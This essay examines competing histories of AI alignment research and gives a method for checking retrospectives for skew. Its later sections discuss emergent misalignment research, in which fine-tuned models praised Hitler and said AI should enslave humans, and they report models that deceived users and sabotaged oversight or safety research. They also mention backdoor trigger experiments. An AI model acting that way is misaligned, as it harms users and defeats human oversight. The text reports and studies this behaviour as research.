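Academics also disagree about where alignment research as a whole comes from. Each account tends to favour somebody's discipline. That is a reason to check the account, but it may still be right.

The oldest proposed ancestor is cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its founder, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He illustrated this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, and Soares used the Mickey Mouse version in 2017. This ancestry benefits control engineers, and it also lets alignment researchers cite a famous man in a famous journal instead of a website.

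Wiener clearly anticipated the outer alignment problem, though not the inner one, about forty years before MIRI existed. It is harder to show that later work derived from his warning. Stuart Russell quotes it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, but he had already been working on the problem for years, and people often find a good quotation after they have formed an opinion.

System safety is a branch of engineering that developed around missiles and aircraft. It explains accidents by looking at how people, machines and organisations worked together, not just at the part that broke. Roel Dobbe applied its lessons to AI in 2022, drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, and later co-wrote a critique of "Concrete Problems". If he is right, safety engineers already have much of the expertise that AI companies need. His approach suits the Hugging Face attack, in which disabled safeguards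 and a badly set up test mattered as well as the agents' behaviour.

Navaie also borrows from aviation and nuclear power, and points out where the comparison fails. Aircraft designers can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but alignment researchers have no accident statistics to derive such a figure from. Engineers also don't usually have to worry that a system will behave better because they are inspecting it. Navaie cites Hubinger and colleagues on that problem. So system safety is a sound source of methods, but it doesn't replace the theorists' work on deception.

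Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, compared alignment to incomplete contracts in a 2018 paper. No contract covers everything. A removal firm's contract may not mention the customer's vase, but the movers know not to smash it, because law and custom fill the gaps. A robot with an incomplete reward function has no law or custom to fill them. The comparison makes law and economics relevant to AI, and it explains the difficulty well. But they offered it as a useful parallel, so a later writer would be wrong to cite them as evidence that alignment grew out of contract theory.

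Other critics think alignment has too much economics in it already. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that the field rests implicitly on economic theory, in particular on the assumption that what people choose reveals what they value. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. Their alternative draws on anthropology, sociology and philosophy, which would gain influence if the field adopted it. (The authors aren't all outsiders, since some of them work at Google.)

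Their criticism of the papers they read is reasonable, but their sample can't support a claim about the field's origins. They started from four well-known papers, mostly about training models on human feedback, and selected from later papers that cited those four. Papers chosen this way will nearly always be about preferences. The oldest of the four dates from 2017, so early theory had little chance of showing up.

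Machine learning researchers can trace alignment to their own field. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the substitute used for learning, says that this gap "is not new to machine learning", and proposes to reduce alignment to generalisation. The paper counts the training data as part of the substitute, so CoinRun's fixed coin would just be a flaw in the data, and the distinction between inner and outer alignment would largely disappear. This makes alignment a topic in learning theory, which machine learning researchers already know. The paper is right that the gap is old, but Ngo's objection still applies because someone has to say what the true objective is before anyone can measure the gap.

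"AI Safety for Everyone" (2025), a literature review by Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, presents safety research as a natural extension of older work on making technology safe. They worry that tying the field to existential risk puts off researchers who don't share that concern. Their review shows that much safety research deals with the practical faults of current systems. But they looked mainly at peer-reviewed papers, and much early theory never went through peer review. That selection is reasonable for a survey of the academic literature, but it makes the review poor evidence on whether that literature was influenced by forums and MIRI reports.

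"Mind the Gap!", which Roytburg and Miller published in December 2025, gives nearly the opposite history. It runs from Bostrom and Yudkowsky through "Concrete Problems" and treats the theorists as founders. Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics separately, to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Separate origins suit them because they strengthen the case for their plan to bring the two fields together. Treating the theorists as founders is sound for the worry about human extinction, but much less so for problems such as distributional shift, which already had their own literatures.

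Their numbers make the history look better supported than it is. They used keywords and a language model to select a sample from 102,329 conference papers, then mapped the co-authorships. Just 5% of the papers in the sample accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two camps. But the papers date from 2020 to 2025, so they can't show what happened in 2014 or 2016.

Their figure of 83% for collaborations within one camp is also hard to interpret. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. An overall share well above both is almost impossible unless they either counted pairs of authors who work on both subjects or left such authors out.

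They studied co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy and imperfect sign of who has absorbed whose ideas, a view Gilbert would have shared. But a map of co-authors can't show whether anyone on it had read Bostrom, so their account of where safety research came from rests on their own reading of the literature.

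## How to read histories written by people who changed sides and by critics

Academic accounts of where alignment came from are mostly about who deserves credit. But saying that today's AI companies grew out of early alignment theory can also be an accusation, because it implies that the people who worried most about dangerous AI may have helped to build it.

Richard Ngo makes this accusation in a 2026 LessWrong series, which he planned in five parts. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and he now works on agent foundations.

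### Ngo's charge against his own field

Ngo thinks the early theorists saw unusually clearly. He says Omohundro's paper contains nothing surprising, but no other community could reliably take such simple ideas about AI and build on them. He also credits the early theorists with the idea that a trained system might have goals other than those it was trained for. In his view, science advances through new concepts that gradually replace old ones, and universities have become better at rejecting such concepts than at producing them. He calls agent foundations the only part of alignment that consistently aims at this kind of progress, and so the only part he would recommend promoting in general.

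Ngo says the funders then followed prestige. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and later wrote that MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements had influenced him most. He changed his mind after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* persuaded some well-known people. Ngo thinks Karnofsky then repeated the mistake by giving most of the money to prestigious institutions. Alignment researchers also recast their ideas to suit machine learning researchers, and one result was "goal misgeneralization."

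In the second part, *What just happened?*, Ngo charges that work done in the name of safety made AI more powerful. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Christiano and Amodei both worked on it at OpenAI. Ngo thinks someone interested only in more powerful models would have done little of the work differently. The work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better, and contributed to ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into the industry.

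Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers with OpenAI's report that its testers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. OpenAI's sentence, as he quotes it, mentions only GPT-3, but he adds in brackets that OpenAI had also trained the larger model on examples, and refers to a figure in the InstructGPT paper. That figure is the first thing for a reader to check, because a preference over a GPT-3 without this training would not count against Christiano's claim.

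Ngo also attacks an argument about "overhangs". Suppose the world already has enough chips for a much stronger AI system, but nobody has worked out how to use them. A later discovery could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so it may be safer to make progress now and put those chips to use. Christiano used this argument to defend work on language models. Ngo replies that progress usually builds on itself, so starting earlier gets people further. He adds that safety researchers found reasons to speed up nearly everything AI depends on, even US visas for AI researchers. He accepts that a real bottleneck could make the argument work in a particular case.

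One reader of the series suggested a simpler explanation, which is that while models were weak, making them more capable was much easier than aligning them, and that anyone who warns people that advanced AI is important will inspire some of them to build it. This explanation accepts the same events, but if it is right, there may have been no better course, and Ngo's account of motives explains much less.

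At least one detail in the series is skewed. Ngo writes that the main "rationalization" Daniel Dewey gave for not funding MIRI more generously was the lack of support for its work among AI researchers. Dewey did give that reason, but by his own figures it mattered far less than his doubt that MIRI's mathematics would apply to real systems. Ngo's version fits a story about prestige better than Dewey's explanation does.

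### What a disclosure of interest fixes

In a footnote to his praise of agent foundations, Ngo concedes that readers could see him as "talking my book", a traders' phrase for recommending an investment you already own. He adds that he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, while he worked as an engineer, studied for a doctorate in philosophy, and then moved into forecasting and AI governance. He took up agent foundations only two years ago, without a strong mathematical background, for the kinds of reasons he gives in the series.

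This answers the suspicion that he recommends agent foundations because he was trained in it. He says the arguments led him to the career, and readers can check much of that against his published work. But having staked his career on a judgement, he now has a reason to keep defending it. The footnote also covers only his recommendation, although he has an interest in the history too, since a story in which funders foolishly neglected MIRI helps the case for funding agent foundations today.

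Disclosure can even make matters worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with advice from others who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Readers who see a disclosure still have to check for the bias it points to.

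*Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes a more concrete interest. A company called Resolution offered Ngo a job doing agent foundations research, then withdrew the offer because it feared his political opinions would make hiring harder. One of the people he had spoken to there was Geoffrey Irving, whom he lists in the series among those who supported scaling up language models at OpenAI. Writing that went against Ngo's interest if he still hoped for the job, but if he had already lost it, a reader might wonder whether he wrote it out of grievance.

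The way he handles corrections is better evidence of good faith. When a researcher who had worked in an MIT machine learning lab around 2000 disputed a claim in Ngo's draft, Ngo dropped the claim and printed the objection in full. He also added Yudkowsky's role in introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel after reading about it in Mallaby's book. But he says he didn't show the series to most of the people he names before publishing it, so they could correct him only afterwards.

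### The plan Ngo left out

Wei Dai made the most important objection to the first post. Ngo says Karnofsky was misled about AI for eight years, but he doesn't mention that MIRI spent about as long planning to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that attempt. Dai has his own record to defend, since he had argued against the plan as early as 2004.

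Ngo answered that he mostly blames Karnofsky for making a similar mistake right after those eight years, and asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to MIRI's stated plans from about 2013 and said he couldn't remember MIRI clearly retracting them. He also recalled Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, telling him that MIRI had been recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI.

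MIRI's statements partly support him. In a video that appeared by 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and "'Someone' is us." In 2013 MIRI changed its bylaws to say that it would build such a system "as necessary", and Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, hoped that wouldn't be necessary. MIRI's 2017 fundraising post still called for a minimal aligned AGI, to be built by a "strategically adequate" project. So MIRI still had the ambition after 2016, but it had a more limited machine in mind and was less certain that it would be the builder.

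Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand agency, and a group that had managed this would have been much less confused about what to do next. MIRI later reported limited progress on the research it had started in 2017, and no known disaster followed. But because the plan stalled at its first step, we can infer little from this about whether the later steps were safe.

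Ngo also complained that Dai kept listing MIRI's mistakes without explaining how they affected particular claims in the post. The complaint is fair for some examples, but this one does bear on the post's argument. A funder who doubted MIRI because it lacked famous supporters may have been following prestige, but doubting that a handful of people should try to build a world-changing machine was a good reason. Readers need to know about the plan to consider that reason. Ngo did mention it in *What just happened?* and referred readers to Dai's comment.

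Another early contributor to agent foundations disagreed with Ngo about the field's usefulness. One of the field's papers credits him with its main result, but he wrote that the field has little connection to aligning the systems companies are now developing, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. He loves the work and would presumably like others to value it, so his opinion deserves more weight than the same opinion from a rival.

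Ngo's broad definition of the field also helps his case. A reader who thought Christiano and Amodei's approach had been vindicated listed some promising safety research, including early work on games with many agents and on using causal diagrams to define an agent. Ngo replied that he counts both as agent foundations. Under the narrow definition, which covers only MIRI's 2014 agenda, both would be evidence that other people's theories were doing well.

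### Admitting a mistake

Courts are more willing to believe a statement that damages the speaker, because people seldom invent such things about themselves. This only applies if the statement is damaging when it is made, though, and confessions in retrospectives often concern views or conduct the writer has already disowned, so they may do the writer little damage.

Ngo says that he once strongly downvoted a LessWrong post questioning the community's silence about AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. When he reread the post, he was horrified by how "sycophantic" he had been. This is good evidence that at least one researcher discouraged criticism out of fear. But he would have risked more by admitting it while he worked at OpenAI, and the confession, made in 2026, also supports his argument that fear kept people quiet.

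Dylan Matthews also published a confession in 2026. As a journalist at an effective altruism conference in 2015, he was dismayed by how much people talked about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement capable of helping poor people and animals. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and says so in the essay. The people he thanks for comments include Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for the same funder. Admitting a public mistake must hurt, but by admitting this one he also tells his colleagues and many of their grantees that they were right. His writing about AI from 2015 until he took the job would help show whether he had changed his mind before he joined.

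He claims only that the AI worriers were right to be open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. He says they disagreed about its dangers then and still do. He recalls meeting Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research, and praises the bets they made with their careers. But he admits that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and people who later became important are easier to remember. He doesn't mention the attendees whose bets failed.

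Matthews now trusts this community "much, much more". As evidence he cites the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made in late 2024 about AI in 2025, which he says were very accurate, though too low on company revenue. Their record supports trusting Cotra and Wildeford about the near future. He calls the wider rule blunt, and links to an account of some predictions that turned out badly for the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists.

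A reader replied that films had spread the same ideas for decades, citing *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). He suggested that the Pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements about AI without any safety movement. He also disclosed an interest, just as Ngo did in his footnote, by admitting that he didn't want to "take the ego hit" of giving up his scepticism.

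He may well be right about the general public. In *2001* a computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, which is close to what Omohundro predicted 40 years later. But films don't explain some of the most important decisions. Altman, for example, named Yudkowsky when he described how OpenAI came to exist. The reply is also about influence, and the theorists could have been right about where AI was going even if they changed nothing.

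The same reader thought companies would have studied what happens inside their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Someone tested this by counting citations to recent papers on the subject. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI, and other companies had far fewer. If customer demand were the whole explanation, the other companies should have done about as much research. The person who did the count called the search crude, and differences in research budgets could also explain part of the gap.

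### Descent from eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a much less flattering ancestry in 2024. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and later founded the research institute DAIR. Torres once supported longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and is now a fierce critic of it.

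Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*. Most of these movements expect technology to transform humanity, and transhumanists want to use it to overcome human limits. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says Gebru and Torres wanted to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They trace the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist among people building AGI. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to the same origins.

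The links in this chain vary in strength. Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the Eugenics Society soon afterwards. This connects the word to eugenics through him, but it doesn't show that Californian Extropians in the 1990s got their values from him. There is better evidence that the early rationalists came partly from transhumanism. Ngo, who admires them, writes that they came mainly from transhumanist mailing lists and economics blogs, and he has no reason to invent the transhumanist connection.

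Two replies came from people close to the criticized groups. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a transhumanist institute, called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, and accused Torres of taking thought experiments out of context. The point about lumping is sound, though all three writers have reputations to protect. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AGI and OpenAI wants to build it, so shared ancestry can't explain either position.

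### When an origin matters

The genetic fallacy is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable method, but later experiments confirmed that benzene has a ring structure.

The origin of a claim matters more when people have little else to judge it by. Anyone can check Omohundro's reasoning that most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so it makes no difference which philosophers he had read. But an estimate that AI has a 50% chance of taking over depends heavily on the judgement of the person who gives it, so it is reasonable to ask what influenced that judgement and whether they would have reached it without those influences. If the answers make the judgement look unreliable, we lose a reason to believe the estimate, but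 we haven't learned that it is too high.

History can also be direct evidence of people's motives. Much of Gebru and Torres's argument is about why companies pursue AGI, so it would be unfair to dismiss all of it as a genetic fallacy. But to show that eugenicist attitudes persist, Gebru and Torres need evidence about the people working on AGI now, such as what those people say, whom they hire or whom their systems harm. It would still be a fallacy to conclude that misaligned AI isn't dangerous because some of those who warned about it were transhumanists. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of machines dominating people to Wiener's 1960 warning, which is older than most of the movements in the acronym.

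Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the genealogy, so a reader can accept it without any view on Huxley. They say engineers can test a system built for a definite task, but can't adequately test something as undefined as AGI for safety. Navaie agrees that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, but thinks better standards of evidence would still help, as they do in medicine, where trials can't cover every patient.

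### How a community comes to know things

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the present more closely in their 2024 study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the concept by studying physicists and molecular biologists, so saying that a field has one is not in itself a criticism.

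Ahmed and colleagues trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, then examine how the ideas spread. A talk summary from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, lists four places to look: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It describes a culture that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and whose members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations.

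If the same small community advises people on their careers, publishes their arguments and awards them prizes, agreement among its members is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have learned their views from one another. The problem is worst for forecasts that nobody can check for decades. For forecasts that can already be checked, such as the ones Matthews cites, readers can ignore the culture and look at the results.

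People both inside and outside the field describe it as separate from academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and in doing so shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Ngo also thinks the early community was unlike academia, but he sees that as its main strength. People who disagree so much about the value of this separation have no shared motive for inventing it.

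The two critical papers are less independent of each other, since both appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, as saying that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can print. Gebru's experience is evidence both for and against this claim. Google objected to her paper on language models, but a computer science conference published it in 2021.

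In the pilot sample where Navaie found no independent checks, nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met his standard for transparency. A sample this small can only hint that the field is better at admitting its limitations than at letting outsiders check its work.

Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe AI safety in detail rather than explore parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship figures suggest that it is only slightly more closed than AI ethics.

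## How to check a retrospective for skew: a worked example

Dylan Matthews recalled people at the 2015 conference whose bets on AI succeeded, and none whose bets failed. Even if everything he wrote about them is accurate, readers could come away with too high an opinion of the group's judgement. Skew is the systematic difference between what a retrospective reports and what the dated record shows. Checking a retrospective sentence by sentence won't reveal it, because it comes from what the writer left out.

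### The procedure

The order of the steps matters because a reader who starts with the retrospective will tend to look for early claims like the ones it mentions.

1. List the early claims before reading the retrospective. Choose them by a rule that has nothing to do with how things turned out, such as every forecast in Omohundro's 2008 paper. Write each one down with its date. Hindsight changes which old sentences seem important, so anyone who has already read the retrospective should ask someone else to make the list.
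2. Mark each claim as a hit, a miss or untested, using dated texts. Decide beforehand what would count as a miss. If nothing could count as one, the claim is untested, however well it seems to fit events. Two people should do the marking separately and then compare.
3. Open the retrospective and count what share of the hits it mentions, and what share of the misses.
4. Look for statements that cost the teller something at the time, especially admissions of not having expected an event.
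5. Compare the account with what the same teller told other audiences about the same claims at about the same time.

Counting can show that an account is skewed but not why. The institution's admissions and what it told other audiences help explain the skew, as do the other tests of motive.

Navaie has planned a count of this kind for alignment papers. His publicly registered protocol specifies what to look for and calls for two people to code each of at least 30 papers, drawn at random from four areas. So far he has reported only his ten-paper pilot. He found no independent checks in those papers, but with so few papers the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as about 28%.

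Two markers can also agree by luck. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 16 of 20 claims and would have agreed on 10 by guessing, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. A low value usually means the claims were too vague to mark, which is a reason to hesitate before calling them accurate predictions.

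### What selection does to a track record

Suppose, with invented numbers, that early theorists made 20 claims that events have since settled, and that 8 of them (40%) proved right. If a retrospective mentions 90% of the hits and 20% of the misses, its readers see on average 7.2 hits and 2.4 misses, so 75% of the claims they see were right.

The general rule is simplest in odds:

apparent odds = true odds × (share of hits mentioned ÷ share of misses mentioned)

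Here the true odds are 8 to 12. Multiplying them by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, gives 3 to 1, which is 75%. A reader who can estimate the two shares from a sample of claims can divide the retrospective's odds by their ratio to recover the true odds.

A short retrospective isn't necessarily skewed. If the writer mentions 30% of the hits and 30% of the misses, readers see far fewer claims, but the hit rate is still 40%. A retrospective that admits many misses may seem honest and still be skewed. If the writer mentions half of the misses and 90% of the hits, the apparent hit rate rises from 40% to about 55%.

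Chance also affects the count. If the 20 claims were a random sample from a larger literature, 8 hits would be compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%, by the formula Navaie uses for his intervals. Small differences between a retrospective and a reader's own count are therefore weak evidence of skew.

The same arithmetic applies to denial. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a paper has ten forerunners, five on forums and five in journals. Its authors cite one forum post and all five journal articles. Anyone who goes by the references will put the forums' share at one in six, or 17%, when it was 50%. Every reference is correct, and the authors can truthfully say that they cited a forum.

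The list of forerunners is the weak point of this calculation. A devoted reader of LessWrong could name fifty obscure posts and make almost any bibliography look like a denial of descent. Texts from both sides therefore have to meet the same rule to get on the list. One possible rule is that a stranger could recognise the paper's main idea in the earlier text.

### The discovery of emergent misalignment

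A real result is messier. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model on insecure code made it express a wish to harm people. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behaviour that spreads from one narrow training task to many unrelated ones. Within days, people began to argue about who had expected the result. Several groups have since repeated the experiment.

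The discovery was an accident. Betley explained, in a conversation reprinted in thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, that his group had first trained models to write insecure code for a different project, which studied whether a model can describe its own trained behaviour. When the researchers asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, and the researchers then checked whether the scores were accurate.

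The method was fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper that repeats and extends the work, describes the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time and gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, against 0% for the original. Some of the answers said that AI should enslave humans.

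In Betley and colleagues' comparisons, neither secure code nor insecure code that the user had asked for had this effect. A model trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase misbehaved on other tasks only after the trigger too. Even training on number sequences full of "evil" numbers such as 666 produced some misalignment.

### How well the result has held up

The OpenAI researchers produced the effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, which matters because a reward carries much less information than 6,000 written examples. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on correct code for 35 steps nearly eliminated the bad answers.

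Their results varied. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, although they deceived users more and were more willing to sabotage oversight. But a model at Anthropic that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became broadly misaligned. Evans told Qureshi (2026) in a podcast interview that this model tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic's staff used it on a real codebase.

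Other researchers have found the effect fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in one model and at first found that 40 good examples were enough to realign the model, which stayed aligned even when they retrained it on bad ones. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and once they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and the effect shrank by an average of 52.5%.

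The headline rate also depends on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes this criticism of the whole literature, reporting that a single rate varies with the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave quite differently. thezvi noted that even when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model gave a misaligned answer only about half the time. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter grader than Betley's, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with his 20%.

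A retrospective can therefore safely include the claim that narrow training on bad behaviour can make some models misbehave broadly, but claiming that insecure code turns models evil would go too far.

### Marking the early claims

A few well-known early claims are enough to show how the marking works.

| Early claim | Dated text | Mark against this experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A goal with something missing can lead to disaster | Yudkowsky's wishes essay, 2007 | Untested. The training data showed the model harmful behaviour and didn't merely leave something out. |
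| Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist correction | Omohundro, 2008 | Untested. The main tests asked questions and gave the model nothing to gather. |
| A superintelligence could know what its makers meant and still not do it | Bensinger's genie essay, 2013 | Untested. These models are far from superintelligent. |
| Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Untested. The claim is about which minds are possible, not which ones this training produces. |
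| A search for successful programs can find one with a goal of its own | Yudkowsky on optimization daemons, 2016 | Untested. Nobody showed that the models were searching for anything. |

Someone who wants to credit early theory could replace these with the broader claim that training gives systems tendencies their designers didn't intend. That is true here, but it would also have been true if training on insecure code had made the model worse at French. To count as a hit, the early text would have to say something about bad behaviour spreading from one subject to others.

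Wang and colleagues' score is a reasonable measure of villainous talk, but its definition of misalignment also makes it a poor test of Omohundro's argument. They count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes something illegal or unethical. An answer in which the model only says it would like more power doesn't count, though a wish for power is closer to what Omohundro worried about than praise for dictators is.

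The marks also rule out using the result against early theory. In the discussion that thezvi collected, Yo Shavit called the result further evidence that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a claim about intelligence and goals, describes reality poorly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered that the thesis was a reply to people who thought a clever enough machine would discover the moral law and follow it. Shavit accepted this narrow version and said he objected to using the thesis as a guide to what the world will look like. His complaint is fair against anyone who uses it that way, but a retrospective should mark Bostrom's sentence separately from the later use of the thesis as a forecast.

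### Who expected it

After the paper came out, many people said the result was obvious. Evans had prepared for this. Before publishing, his group showed researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. He reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans.

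A scientist gains from a surprising result, so Evans had an interest in this answer. But the respondents were surveyed before they knew the outcome, so the survey is much better evidence than anyone's later memory. It is also the nearest thing to a direct test of what early theory implied. Evans described the respondents as AI safety researchers, many of whom would have known the theory. If the theory had clearly implied this result, they should have been less surprised.

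Retelling has already made the survey's result sound slightly stronger. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) says that a survey of experts "failed to predict" the result. If this is Evans's survey, the experts rated a list of outcomes written by someone else, and nobody asked them for their own predictions. Rating an outcome as surprising is close to failing to predict it, but a careful retrospective would keep the original wording.

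A few people had a better claim to foresight. Colin Fraser, a commentator on language models, wrote that he had predicted the result and was still surprised. He had expected that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, a prediction thezvi judged correct but too vague to earn much credit. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern asked whether the result was finally hard evidence for the "Waluigi effect", a name from a 2023 LessWrong post which argued that training a model to play a good character also makes it easier to bring out that character's opposite.

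That post is dated and fairly specific, so it is a stronger candidate for anticipation than anything in the table, but it still isn't a clear hit. thezvi doubted that the models had simply inverted their training, since OpenAI had presumably never trained GPT-4o to avoid the number 666. The post also appeared seven years after the end of early theory. A retrospective can credit LessWrong with a near miss or a partial hit in 2023, but it can't extend that credit to MIRI's 2014 work.

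### Yudkowsky's reaction

The most useful testimony comes from Yudkowsky, who responded within days. "I wouldn't have called this outcome," he wrote, adding that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. His reputation rests largely on having seen early how AI could go wrong, yet he publicly admitted that he hadn't foreseen this result. Readers can check any later claim that his theory predicted emergent misalignment against that admission.

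He called it good news because, if training a model to write bad code also makes it cruel, the model seems to store good code and good conduct as linked values. Developers might then be able to push AI systems further before one turned on them, and use those systems for work such as biotechnology. He didn't think this would save anyone, because he expected a superintelligence to sort out its own goals. He called his reading extremely speculative, said that a bug or a better explanation could overturn it within a week, and warned that it is "very easy to overstate tiny little signs of hope".

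By 4 March, Clark (2025) had passed the reaction on to two mailing lists under the title *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!* The message body quotes Yudkowsky's sentence with the word "possibly", but the title omits it, and people often remember only titles. A historian who relied on the title would report that Yudkowsky welcomed a result that he thought didn't change the eventual outcome.

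Others thought the result was bad news. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he already believed good behaviour generalises well, so the only new information for him was that bad behaviour can spread in ways nobody anticipated. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly because they had expected different things. A retrospective that quoted only one of them would misrepresent how the field reacted.

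Later experiments give Yudkowsky's reading mixed support. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets developed the same internal representation of misalignment, and that training produced a broadly misaligned model more stably and efficiently than a narrowly misaligned one. Li and colleagues found this similarity between models trained on medical and financial advice. But in one model they found almost none between medical advice and insecure code (an average of −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1), and secure code was Yudkowsky's example of something in the tangle. Training on insecure code still affects other behaviour, so the two are connected somehow, but perhaps not through anything as central as he supposed.

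### The laboratories' versions

Wang and colleagues say that their work directly builds on Betley's paper. Anthropic's *persona vectors*, a page about measuring traits such as malice inside a model, calls emergent misalignment surprising and says the finding inspired some of Anthropic's work. Both laboratories credit an outside group, and the dates are consistent with this.

Neither gives early theory a role in the discovery, and nothing in the dated record suggests that they should. There are other links. Betley's group adapted its insecure code from a 2024 dataset by Evan Hubinger and others, and Hubinger was the lead author of the 2019 paper on inner alignment that MIRI supported. Evans once worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Of the six parts of a lineage claim, these links support people and, through the borrowed data, method, but not prediction. Hubinger's dataset was for studying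 models with hidden backdoors, and Betley's group found something with its own version that nobody had been looking for.

The laboratories differ more over whom they credit for the persona explanation, in which training changes the character the model plays. Wang and colleagues cite five earlier works in their discussion of personas, all academic. Anthropic's technical post lists six forerunners, three of whom (janus, Steven Byrnes and nostalgebraist) wrote on forums or blogs.

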